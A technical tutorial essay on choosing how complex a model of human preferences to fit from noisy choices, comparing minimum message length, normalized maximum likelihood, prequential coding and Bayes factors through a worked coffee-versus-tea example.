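# Model selection and complexity penalties for inferring human preferences from noisy choices

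## Preferences, noisy choices and code length

Preference inference is the statistical problem of working out what people want from what they choose. Economists have worked on it for most of a century, and AI researchers rely on it when they train systems on human feedback. It is hard because people choose inconsistently. Someone who takes coffee on Monday may take tea on Tuesday, and a sufficiently detailed model will fit a pattern to the switch whether or not one exists. Model selection is the branch of statistics that deals with how detailed a model should be. Many of its methods impose a complexity penalty, so that extra detail is accepted only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. Minimum message length (MML), developed by the computer scientist Chris Wallace, and minimum description length (MDL), a family of methods that goes back to Jorma Rissanen, measure both the fit and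 the penalty in bits.

Suppose a person chooses between coffee and tea every morning and every evening for 100 days, and picks coffee on 74 mornings and 62 evenings. The person may like coffee more in the morning, or may like it equally at both times, with the difference due to chance.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

A utility function gives each option a number for how much the person wants it. Some sets of preferences can't be represented this way. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) sets out two consistency conditions. The first is that the person never ranks x above y and also y above x. The second is that if x is no better than z, and z is no better than y, then x is no better than y. When the set of options is finite, a utility function can represent any preferences that meet both conditions.

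Utilities alone would predict the same drink every time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, cite extensive evidence that people who face the same options repeatedly often choose differently. An analyst therefore needs a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice from the utilities of the options and a model of error. Applied economists mostly use random utility models, in which each option's utility receives a random disturbance at the moment of choice and the person takes whichever option is then highest. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities), the probabilities have a simple closed form, as Betancourt shows in *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026). For two options A and B it is the logit rule:

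P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B) / noise))

Here u_A and u_B are the two utilities, and the noise level measures how far choices randomly depart from the highest-utility option. The probability is 0.5 when the utilities are equal, 0.73 when the gap between them equals the noise level, and 0.95 when the gap is three times the noise level. Bierlaire explains in his *Note on the scale parameter* that all options become equally likely as the noise grows without limit, and that the probability of taking the better option approaches 1 as the noise approaches zero.

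The rule has several names because several fields arrived at it separately. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model after a 1952 paper, though *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Psychologists associate it with Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. AI researchers usually call it Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes that version, which replaces the noise level with a "rationality parameter" β. β is one divided by the noise level, so a high β means consistent choices.

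With more than two options, the probability of each is exp(u/noise) divided by the sum of exp(u/noise) over all the options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also lists this rule under the name multinomial logit. Luce's axiom can then give odd results, as in a standard example that Betancourt works through. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The logit rule now gives each option a probability of one third, so adding the red bus reduces the probability of driving from a half to a third. *LESS is More* (2020) builds a different choice rule for robotics partly because of such near-duplicates.

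This difficulty doesn't arise in a choice between two drinks, and the exact shape of the noise then matters little. Gaussian noise gives the probit rule, and Hamilton and colleagues report that fitted logit and probit models are usually very similar. Neither model covers errors that consistently lean one way, such as those from false beliefs or poor planning. Evans models such errors in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*.

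### What choices alone leave open

The logit rule depends on the utilities and the noise level only through (u_A − u_B)/noise. The choice probabilities therefore stay the same if we add a constant to both utilities, or if we multiply the utilities and the noise level by the same factor. For example, a utility gap of 1 with a noise level of 1 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 10 with a noise level of 10. Analysts usually deal with this by setting the noise level to 1. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the fitted model in a particular setting.

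A coffee probability of 0.74 corresponds to a gap of 1.05 times the noise level, and 0.62 corresponds to a gap of 0.49 times the noise level. The person's preference for coffee over tea may be about half as strong in the evening, or it may be unchanged while the person, being tired, chooses about twice as erratically. Both explanations give the same probabilities for every cup, so further choices between the same two drinks can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an assumption, usually that noise is constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods for learning reward functions from human feedback treat β as a single fixed parameter.

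Even inferring which option a person prefers from choices alone requires an assumption about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that a person can choose x over y more than half the time and still have a higher average utility for y, if the noise is asymmetric enough. Suppose coffee's utility is 1 unit higher than tea's on 68 occasions in 100, and 3 units lower on the other 32. The person mostly drinks coffee, yet the average gap is 0.68 − 0.96 = −0.28, in favour of tea. Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. People decide faster when the options are further apart in utility, so if tea had occasional large advantages, the choices of tea would be unusually quick. If coffee is the majority choice and the tea choices are not much quicker than the coffee choices, coffee has the higher utility whatever the shape of the noise. But most data sets have no response times, so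 analysts assume symmetric noise. The calculations below do the same, and hold the noise level constant through the day.

### Sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the same problem for a person whose actions change the situation they face next, as when driving a car. The utility function becomes a reward function, which gives a number to each state and action. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the rewards it makes reachable later. A simple choice model applies the logit rule to these values at every step and multiplies the probabilities of the successive actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most popular formulation, which likewise treats a person's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. They also stress that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of these differ only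 in ways that never affect the best course of action, such as scale, while others imply different actions in states that the person never visited. Brevity was part of the appeal from the beginning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's remark of 2000 that a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy, which specifies what to do in each state.

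### Overfitting

The likelihood of a choice model is the probability it gives to the choices the person made. To fit a model by maximum likelihood, the analyst picks the parameter values that maximize this probability. Model 1 for the coffee drinker has one utility gap for the whole day. Its best fit gives coffee a probability of 0.68, which is the overall share (136 of 200 choices). Model 2 has one gap for mornings and another for evenings, and its best fit gives coffee a probability of 0.74 in the morning and 0.62 in the evening.

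Model 2 cannot fit worse than model 1, because it contains model 1 as the special case in which the two gaps are equal. Adding any further parameter, such as a separate gap for Tuesdays or for rainy days, likewise either raises the best likelihood or leaves it unchanged. A model with its own gap for each of the 200 occasions can give every observed choice a probability arbitrarily close to 1, but it makes no prediction about day 101. Grünwald illustrates this problem, which statisticians call overfitting, with polynomials in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A polynomial with enough terms passes exactly through any set of points, so it fits their noise and typically misses new points from the same source by a wide margin.

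In preference inference, the analyst wants the fitted utilities themselves, and someone may act on them, so errors in them matter beyond the bad forecasts they produce. Even if the coffee drinker's taste is constant, the preference fitted by model 2 is more than twice as strong in the morning as in the evening. A person who takes coffee with probability 0.68 at both times of day would produce counts that differ by 12 or more in roughly 8 of every 100 experiments of this size.

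### Why a probability is a code length

To trade off a model's fit against its detail, we need to measure both in the same unit. Information theory provides one by treating each probability as the length of a message.

With 0 for heads and 1 for tails, a record of 100 fair coin tosses takes 100 bits. Grünwald shows by counting that a code chosen in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits, because there are 2^100 possible records and far fewer short binary strings to use as codewords.

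If a coin lands heads three times as often as tails, heads should get the shorter codeword, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Encoding tosses in pairs gets around this limit. The codewords are 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends without separators. The pairs have probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the average is 27/16 bits per pair, or 0.84 bits per toss. Longer blocks can bring the average closer to the minimum of 0.81 bits per toss. This minimum is the average when each outcome's code length is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is 0.415 bits for heads and 2 bits for tails. At these lengths, a typical run of 100 tosses, with 75 heads and 25 tails, takes 81.1 bits.

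The general rule is that

code length = −log₂(probability)

and it works in both directions. For every probability distribution there is a code with these lengths, give or take rounding, and every code of this comma-free kind implies a distribution. Fractions of a bit do no harm, because a code for the whole sequence needs rounding only once, at a cost of at most one bit. Probabilities of independent choices multiply, so their code lengths add. And a code that assumes the wrong probabilities is wasteful: on 100 tosses of a fair coin that happen to give 50 heads, the 3-to-1 code needs 120.8 bits, well above the 100 of the plain record.

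The parameters with the highest likelihood therefore give the data the shortest code. Shortening the code by one bit means the model makes the observed choices twice as probable.

### The coffee drinker in bits

Under model 1, each coffee takes 0.556 bits to encode and each tea takes 1.644, so 136 coffees and 64 teas take 180.9 bits. Model 2 encodes the mornings in 82.7 bits and the evenings in 95.8, for a total of 178.5. The baseline is a fair coin, equivalent to having no preference.

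| Model | Fitted probability of coffee | Utility gap ÷ noise level | Bits for the 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0 | 200.0 |
| Model 1: one gap | 0.68 | 0.75 | 180.9 |
| Model 2: one gap for each time of day | 0.74 mornings, 0.62 evenings | 1.05 mornings, 0.49 evenings | 178.5 |

The first parameter saves 19.1 bits, which leaves little doubt that the person leans towards coffee. The second saves only another 2.4 bits, so model 2 makes the observed choices about five times as probable as model 1 does. Some saving was certain in advance, because the two shares were bound to differ a little by chance.

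Whether the second parameter improves prediction depends on the real probabilities. If the real probability is 0.68 all day, encoding the next 100 days of choices will take an average of 183.3 bits with model 2's fitted values and 180.9 with model 1. If the real probabilities are 0.74 and 0.62, model 2 will average 178.5 bits and model 1 will still need 180.9. Choosing the wrong model therefore adds about 2.4 bits in either case. The best fit to the first 100 days can't show when to leave the parameter out, because model 2 would fit those days better in both cases. These totals also cover only the choices. A reader needs the fitted probabilities to decode the message, so a complete message must include them, one for model 1 and two for model 2. A saving of 2.4 bits on the choices justifies the second parameter only if stating it takes fewer bits than that.

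## How precisely a preference parameter should be stated

A fitted probability is a real number, and most real numbers have infinitely many digits. A finite message can't contain them all, so the sender has to round. Wallace's MML optimizes the amount of rounding, and the optimum determines how many bits are needed to state the parameter.

### The two-part message

*Introduction to Minimum Message Length Inference* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) describes a message with two parts. The assertion states a model and its parameter values, and the detail encodes the data using that model. The receiver already knows the possible models, the number of choices, and the prior, a probability distribution over parameter values that both sides agree on before anyone sees the choices. Values that are more probable under the prior have shorter codewords. Minimum message length inference selects the assertion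 that makes the whole message shortest.

Suppose the prior for model 1 treats every coffee probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The sender and receiver divide this range into cells of equal width, and the sender states only the cell. A cell of width 0.25 has a prior probability of 0.25, so stating it takes 2 bits. The receiver decodes the choices using the value at the middle of the cell. This value usually differs slightly from the best fit, so the choices take more than the 180.9 bits the best fit needs. Narrower cells reduce this excess but have longer codewords.

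| Cell width | Bits to state the cell | Average bits lost to rounding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.45 | 5.45 |
| 0.114 | 3.13 | 0.72 | 3.85 |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.14 | 4.46 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 6.65 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.00 | 9.97 |

200 choices are too few to justify stating the preference parameter to two decimal places. Doing so takes 2.8 bits more than using cells of width 0.114, and this difference is larger than the number of bits model 2 saved on the choices.

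### Strict MML on ten choices

Equal cells are only a convenience. Strict MML, the exact version of the method, uses whichever set of estimates gives the shortest expected message. It groups the possible data sets instead of the parameter values and assigns one estimate to each group. The sender and receiver agree on the groups before the data arrive.

Ten choices between coffee and tea can include anywhere from 0 to 10 coffees, and under the uniform prior each of these 11 counts has probability 1/11. Stating a group costs minus the base-2 logarithm of its total probability. The best estimate for a group is its average share of coffees. This is the optimal grouping that Makalic and Schmidt report:

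| Coffees in ten choices | Estimated probability of coffee | Utility gap ÷ noise level | Bits for the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | minus infinity | 3.46 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 1.46 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1 | infinity | 3.46 |

Sending the count this way takes 3.647 bits on average. A single group with an estimate of 0.5 would take 5.01 bits. Eleven groups, one for each count, would take 4.92 bits by Makalic and Schmidt's formula, although their printed figure is 9.84. Sending the order of the drinks as well would add the same average amount to every scheme.

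These estimates look crude next to maximum likelihood estimates. Someone who takes coffee 5 times in 10 gets an estimate of 0.70, and someone who takes it 4 times gets 0.25. The mirror-image grouping (0, 1 to 5, 6 to 9, and 10) has the same code length but would give the first person 0.30. Makalic and Schmidt note that the optimum need not be unique and consider this harmless because all the optimal codes are equally efficient. It matters more for preference inference, because the two codes imply opposite preferences for the first person. When a count is near the border of a group, a strict MML estimate is a poor guide to which option the person prefers.

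The best grouping is easy to find here because the counts have a natural order and each group is a run of neighbours. There are 1,024 ways to cut 11 counts into runs, and an algorithm by Farr and Wallace finds the best one without trying them all. Without an order, there would be 678,570 ways to group 11 data sets, and the number grows faster than exponentially as data sets are added. Model 2 has no such order because its data are pairs of counts, of which 10,201 are possible. *SMML estimators for 1-dimensional continuous data* (Dowty, 2012) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a feasible time. It gives an exact method for a class of one-parameter models with continuous data. A follow-up, *SMML estimators for exponential families with continuous sufficient statistics* (2013), studies models with more parameters and still describes the calculation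 as difficult.

### The Wallace-Freeman formula

In 1987 Wallace and Freeman published an approximation that avoids this search. It again uses cells of parameter values, and determines how wide the cell around each value should be. The derivation is simplest with natural logarithms, which give lengths in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

Suppose a single parameter θ has a prior density π(θ) that is nearly flat across a cell of width w around the stated value. The cell's prior probability is then about π(θ)w, so the assertion's code length is about −log π(θ) − log w.

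The loss from rounding depends on the Fisher information J(θ), which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the parameter. If the stated value is a distance d from the best fit, the detail grows by about ½J(θ)d². The average of d² across a cell of width w is w²/12, so the average loss is about J(θ)w²/24.

The two terms that depend on w are −log w, which falls as the cell widens, and J(θ)w²/24, which rises. Their sum is smallest where −1/w + J(θ)w/12 = 0, and this gives the best width:

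w = √(12 / J(θ))

At this width the rounding loss is always half a nat, or 0.72 bits. The standard error of an estimate is about 1/√J(θ), so the best cell is about 3.5 standard errors wide. Substituting the width back gives the total length for one parameter:

length = −log π(θ) + ½ log J(θ) + ½ log(1/12) + ½ − log P(choices | θ)

With d parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and its determinant |J(θ)| replaces the single number:

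length = −log π(θ) + ½ log |J(θ)| + (d/2) log κ_d + d/2 − log P(choices | θ)

The lattice constant κ_d describes the shape of the cells. It is the average squared distance from the centre of the best-shaped cell to the points inside it, divided by d, when the cell has a volume of 1. For one parameter, the cells are intervals and κ₁ is 1/12, or 0.0833. For two parameters, the best cells are regular hexagons and κ₂ is 0.0802. *Granger Causal Inference in Multivariate Hawkes Processes by Minimum Message Length* (2023) notes that the optimal constant is not available in general and uses an approximation from Wallace and Freeman's work. The constant changes the message length by at most about a quarter of a bit per parameter, so the approximation has little effect.

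For independent choices of the same kind, J(θ) is proportional to their number. Quadrupling the number of choices halves the cell width and adds one bit to the length needed to state each parameter. This length therefore grows as half the logarithm of the number of choices, which is also the leading term in the Bayesian information criterion. In the coffee-and-tea setting, Makalic and Schmidt find that the formula's expected length is within 0.1 bits of the strict optimum with five or more choices.

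### What the theory guarantees

For decades this derivation was a heuristic. In *Asymptotic Theory and First-Order Bias of the Wallace-Freeman Estimator*, Makalic and Schmidt (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the expected length of a strict MML code with many small cells approaches the formula's value. The prior must be continuous and positive on a bounded region. The Fisher information matrix must be positive definite, so that every change in the parameters alters the probabilities of the data, and it must grow without limit as data accumulate. The rounding loss must also be close to quadratic inside each cell, and the cells must approach the best shape.

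The Wallace-Freeman estimate is the set of parameter values that minimizes the formula. Makalic and Schmidt show that this estimate maximizes a penalized likelihood whose penalty has weight 1/n relative to the average fit per observation. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value and, to leading order, has the same normal distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate. These results assume independent and identically distributed data, a smooth likelihood, and a unique best parameter value away from the boundary of the parameter range. Answers to different questions on a questionnaire count as identically distributed only if the analyst treats the questions as random draws.

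The two estimates differ by an amount of order 1/n, and the 2026 paper gives an explicit expression for it. For model 1, the expression predicts a change of −0.004 in the utility gap, which does fall from 0.754 to 0.750. The correction can matter when there is less data. In Makalic and Schmidt's simulated samples of 20 observations from a Weibull distribution, which engineers use for lifetimes, maximum likelihood overstated the shape parameter by about 7% on average, and the Wallace-Freeman estimate had a much smaller bias.

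The size and direction of the correction depend on the prior. If the prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information (the Jeffreys prior), the penalty is constant and the estimate is the same as maximum likelihood. If the prior is proportional to the Fisher information itself, the estimate for logit and similar models matches the one from Firth's correction, a standard remedy for bias. The coffee drinker is an example of the second case, because a uniform prior on the coffee probability p implies a prior density of p(1 − p) for the utility gap, which is also the Fisher information that one choice provides about the gap.

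The Wallace-Freeman estimator also has a justification that does not involve codes. *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation* (Brand, 2024) states axioms for a reasonable loss function when errors are unacceptable, as in high-stakes decisions. For continuous parameters and discrete data, the usual situation with choices, four axioms about the loss single out this estimator. An analyst who doubts that preferences have anything to do with message lengths could still accept it on these grounds, though the axioms justify only the estimate, not the comparison between models.

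### The coffee drinker's complete message

With a uniform prior on each choice probability, the Wallace-Freeman estimate after y coffees in n choices is (y + ½)/(n + 1). Model 1's estimate is 136.5/201, or 0.679, and its best cell is 0.114 wide. Stating the cell takes 3.13 bits and rounding adds 0.72, for a total of 3.85 bits. Each of Model 2's two parameters is estimated from only 100 choices, so it can be stated less precisely, and the two together take 6.67 bits.

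| Model | Choices observed | Bits for the parameters | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 200 | 0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Model 1: one gap | 200 | 3.85 | 180.9 | 184.7 |
| Model 2: one gap for each time of day | 200 | 6.67 | 178.5 | 185.2 |
| Model 1: one gap | 800 | 4.85 | 723.5 | 728.4 |
| Model 2: one gap for each time of day | 800 | 8.68 | 713.9 | 722.6 |

The message must also identify the model it uses, which takes the same number of bits for each model if they were equally likely beforehand. After 200 choices, model 1's message is 0.4 bits shorter. Makalic and Schmidt explain that a difference in message length can be read as the logarithm of the posterior odds, so 0.4 bits means odds of only about 4 to 3. They treat a difference of about 3.3 bits, or odds of 10 to 1, as substantial.

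Stating the parameters as utility gaps gives the same lengths as stating them as probabilities. Model 1's gap of 0.75 has a Fisher information of 200 × 0.218 = 43.6, so its cell is 0.52 wide and runs from about 0.49 to 1.01. The prior probability of this cell is still 0.114, because the formula does not depend on the parameter's scale. Model 2's two gaps, 1.03 and 0.48, are 0.55 apart, but their cells are about 0.79 and 0.71 wide, so 100 choices at each time of day can barely separate them.

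A result this close depends on the prior. Under the uniform prior for model 2, a person who loves coffee in the morning and never drinks it in the evening is as likely as one whose taste hardly changes. Suppose the analyst instead expects the evening probability to lie within 0.2 of the morning one, with every value in that range equally likely. The penalty for the second parameter then falls by 1.3 bits, and model 2 comes out ahead by 0.9 bits.

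More data would reduce this dependence. If the proportions stayed the same, the two models would have equal description lengths after about 125 days. After 400 days, each parameter takes one more bit to state than it did after 100, but the number of bits Model 2 saves in encoding the choices has grown from 2.4 to 9.6. Model 2's total description is then shorter by nearly 6 bits, which corresponds to odds of more than 50 to 1 in its favor, and the change of prior no longer affects which model has the shorter description.

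### Which choices pin a preference down

Most applications describe options by several features, such as a drink's type and price, and give each feature a weight. The utility gap between two options is then the weighted sum of the differences in their features. Let x be the list of these differences for one question, and p the probability that the person chooses the first option. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the Fisher information for the weights, with the noise level set to 1:

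J = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The sum runs over the questions. In each question's matrix, the entry in row j and column k is p(1 − p) times the jth feature difference times the kth. With a single feature, the matrix sum reduces to the sum of p(1 − p)x².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to take either option, and 0.0099 when they take one of them 99 times in 100. With the same feature differences, a lopsided question provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as an even one. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided question to a match between a chess champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either player. An even choice between two identical cups of coffee provides no information, however, because x is zero. If the options differ in only one feature and the analyst can make that difference as large as they like, the product p(1 − p)x² is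 greatest when the person takes the better option about 92% of the time.

When options have several features, the differences between options also have to vary in direction. Suppose coffee always costs £1 more than tea. However many times the person chooses, the choices reveal only the sum of two effects, the taste for coffee and the reaction to an extra pound. Varying the price difference separates them. The comparisons don't have to link all the options together. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) shows this with four options, one for each combination of having or lacking two features. One question compares the option that has neither feature with the one that has both, which reveals the sum of the two weights. The other compares the two options that have exactly one feature, which reveals the difference between the weights. Together, the answers identify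 both weights, even though nobody compares an option from the first pair with one from the second.

A reward model scores a language model's responses and is trained on comparisons between pairs of them. Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of selecting these pairs, using two data sets and three open language models. One selected the pairs whose outcomes were most uncertain, and another selected the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The best results came from two methods that maximize the determinant of the Fisher information, the same determinant used in the Wallace-Freeman formula. A larger determinant means smaller cells, so these methods select the pairs that justify stating the weights most precisely. The answers came from existing reward models instead of human annotators, so they may have been more regular than people's would be.

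Any such selection is circular, because the best questions depend on p, and p depends on the weights that the analyst is trying to learn. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) calls such designs locally optimal, because each is best only for particular parameter values. Shen and colleagues deal with this by asking questions in batches and refitting the model after each batch. In their tests, smaller batches worked better.

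### Decisions under uncertainty

People are often uncertain about the facts when they choose, and this uncertainty, like noise in their choices, can make their preferences easier to learn. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor's preference is represented by a number c between 0 and 1. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − c. A doctor who minimizes expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A threshold of 0.2 means that the doctor regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

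If the tests always settled the diagnosis, doctors with very different values of c would all make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case no method can estimate c reliably, however many decisions it uses. Patients whose probability of a heart attack is close to c are the informative ones. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

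decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of patients whose probability is near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, the number rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

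Some of these results extend to doctors who make systematic mistakes. If a doctor ignores part of the evidence but makes the best use of the rest, and the analyst knows which part, the same bound holds. If the analyst does not know, the number of decisions needed grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the result requires a further technical condition.

The estimate improves this quickly because Laidlaw and Russell's doctor applies the threshold without random error, so the result doesn't mean that an erratic person is easier to learn from. The error here is inversely proportional to the number of choices, rather than to its square root as under the logit rule, so each doubling of the data justifies one more bit of precision instead of half a bit. The Wallace-Freeman formula doesn't cover this case, because the likelihood drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the values that fit the decisions.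 The analysis also assumes that the analyst knows how likely a heart attack is for each patient, and that the doctor minimizes expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that analysts rarely know these probabilities in practice and that people often don't minimize expected cost.

### A perfectly consistent chooser

Suppose a person chooses coffee on all 20 occasions. Every increase in the utility gap between coffee and the alternative makes this record more probable, so maximum likelihood gives an infinite gap. Statisticians call this separation. With several features, it happens whenever some set of weights predicts every choice correctly. Li and Xu note that separation can occur even when the Fisher information is positive definite, because separation depends on the answers the person happens to give, while the Fisher information depends on the questions and the true weights.

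The Wallace-Freeman estimate of the coffee probability is 20.5/21, or 0.976, which corresponds to a gap of log 41, or 3.71. That is much easier to use than an infinite gap, but it deserves little trust. Its cell is 5.1 wide. On the probability scale the cell extends past 1, so the assumptions behind the formula have failed. The estimated gap also keeps growing for as long as the person stays consistent, and reaches 6.0 after 200 coffees in a row. With the Jeffreys prior it would be infinite from the start. Li and Xu likewise say that with any such correction, the size of the estimate for separated data depends mainly on the strength of the correction.

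Strict MML can also give an infinite gap, because its estimate can be exactly 1. Makalic and Schmidt calculate that this happens for 20 coffees in 20 choices. For 25 in 25, the estimate is 0.96, because the best code groups 23, 24 and 25 coffees together.

The choices support only a lower limit on the gap. If the gap were below 1.8, a run of 20 coffees would happen less than one time in 20. To learn more, the analyst has to make coffee less attractive, for instance by raising its price until the person sometimes takes tea.

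### When Fisher information is singular

The formula can also err in the opposite direction and understate the length needed to state a parameter. After a single choice, the best cell for the coffee probability is 1.5 wide, although the whole range of probabilities is only 1. The cell's supposed prior probability is then 1.5, and the assertion has a length of −0.58 bits, which is impossible. The same thing happens in a large data set if a parameter has almost no effect on the choices. An analyst should therefore check that each cell fits inside the prior's range.

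In the extreme case, the Fisher information matrix is singular, meaning its determinant is zero. This happens if the analyst leaves both the utility gap and the noise level free, because only their ratio affects the choices. The logarithm of the determinant is then minus infinity, and so is the message length. An analyst who applied the formula literally would choose this model over every other, however badly it fitted. The 2026 paper by Makalic and Schmidt leaves singular information matrices to future work.

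Fixing the noise level at 1 removes this problem. For other redundant parameters, Li and Xu show how to add constraints that make the weights unique without changing the predicted answer to any question in the questionnaire. But these constraints can change the predictions for other questions. Suppose the fitted gap is 1 in favour of coffee for the person who always sees coffee priced £1 above tea. Li and Xu's constraint splits this gap equally, giving 0.5 to the taste of coffee and 0.5 to the extra pound, as if the person enjoyed paying more. The model would predict a gap of 0.5 at equal prices, but if the person dislikes paying more, the gap would be above 1.

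## How the main criteria set the penalty

Model 2 encodes the coffee drinker's 200 choices in 2.4 fewer bits than model 1, and under MML its second parameter adds 2.8 bits to the message. Other criteria start from the same 2.4 bits but charge a different amount for the parameter. Their totals all have the form

total = −log₂ p(x | θ̂) + penalty

Here x is the record of n choices, θ stands for the model's k parameters, and θ̂ stands for the parameter values that fit x best. The first term, the fit, is 180.9 bits for model 1 and 178.5 bits for model 2.

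### Normalized maximum likelihood

Ideally, a code would give every possible record its best-fit probability. No code can do this, because these probabilities add up to more than 1. With only two cups, model 1 can fit coffee-coffee and tea-tea perfectly, so each has a best-fit probability of 1. Each of the two mixed records has a best-fit probability of ¼, so the sum is 2.5. Normalized maximum likelihood (NML), the central method in modern MDL, divides by this sum and gives the four records probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. In general,

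p_NML(x) = p(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ_y p(y | θ̂(y))

where y runs over every possible record of n choices. The penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the sum and has the name parametric complexity. For two cups it is 1.32 bits. Makalic and Schmidt give the sum for a count of coffees out of n:

C(n) = Σ_j (n choose j) (j/n)^j ((n − j)/n)^(n − j), with j running from 0 to n

C(200) is 18.4, so model 1 has a complexity of log₂ 18.4 = 4.20 bits. Model 2 treats the choices as two independent sets of 100, so its complexity is log₂ C(100)² = log₂ 13.21² = log₂ 174.5 = 7.45 bits.

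Parametric complexity measures how many records a model class can fit well. A fair coin is a single distribution, so its complexity is zero. The model with a separate gap for each of the 200 occasions can fit all 2^200 records perfectly, so its complexity is 200 bits. Its total is therefore 200 bits for any record, the same as the fair coin's, so it never beats the fair coin. Grünwald explains that the sum roughly counts the distributions in the class that the data could distinguish. By this measure, 200 choices can distinguish about 18 coffee probabilities, and 800 choices about 36.

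NML needs no prior and doesn't assume that the model is true. It minimizes the worst-case regret, where regret is the number of bits a code uses beyond the best fit in hindsight. NML has the same regret for every record, and any other code has a larger regret for at least one. There are finitely many possible choice records, so the normalizing sum is finite, but with continuous data it is often infinite. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, handle such cases by multiplying the likelihood by a luckiness function v(θ), which favours some parameter values over others and need not be a probability distribution.

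For large samples and well-behaved models, the complexity is approximately

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

I(θ) is the Fisher information from a single choice, and the integral covers the whole parameter range. For model 1 the integral is π, and the approximation gives 4.15 bits. (The constant that Grünwald prints for this model is three bits too low, because he uses p(1 − p) as the Fisher information instead of its reciprocal.)

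### Predicting each choice in turn

Prequential coding, short for predictive sequential coding, gets a code length from a series of forecasts. The analyst fits the model to the choices so far, forecasts the next one, converts the probability of the actual choice into bits, and refits:

total = Σ_i −log₂ p(x_i | θ̌(x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

θ̌ is an estimate based only on the earlier choices. Maximum likelihood fails here. After two coffees it gives tea a probability of zero, and a tea on the third occasion would take infinitely many bits. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary coffee and one imaginary tea to the record, which makes the forecast (c + 1)/(m + 2) after c coffees in m choices. The first cup then takes 1 bit. If it is coffee, a second coffee takes 0.58 bits and a tea takes 1.58.

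Over the whole record, model 1 takes 184.5 bits. Model 2, which forecasts mornings from earlier mornings and evenings from earlier evenings, takes 184.7. This calculation has no explicit penalty. Model 2 uses extra bits because it learns each parameter from half as many cups and so makes worse forecasts early on. For a well-behaved model with k parameters, the total exceeds that of the best fit by about (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant.

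### Marginal likelihood and Bayes factors

A Bayesian analyst averages the likelihood over the parameters instead of choosing their best values. The result is the marginal likelihood of model class M:

p(x | M) = ∫ p(x | θ) w(θ) dθ

where w(θ) is the prior density. With a uniform prior on the coffee probability, a record with c coffees in n choices has a marginal likelihood of 1/((n + 1)(n choose c)). For model 1 this takes 7.65 + 176.83 = 184.5 bits, and the same calculation for model 2 gives 184.7. The totals match the prequential ones exactly, because adding one imaginary cup of each kind reproduces the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior.

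The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Here it is 1.18 in favour of model 1, so the data barely distinguish the two models.

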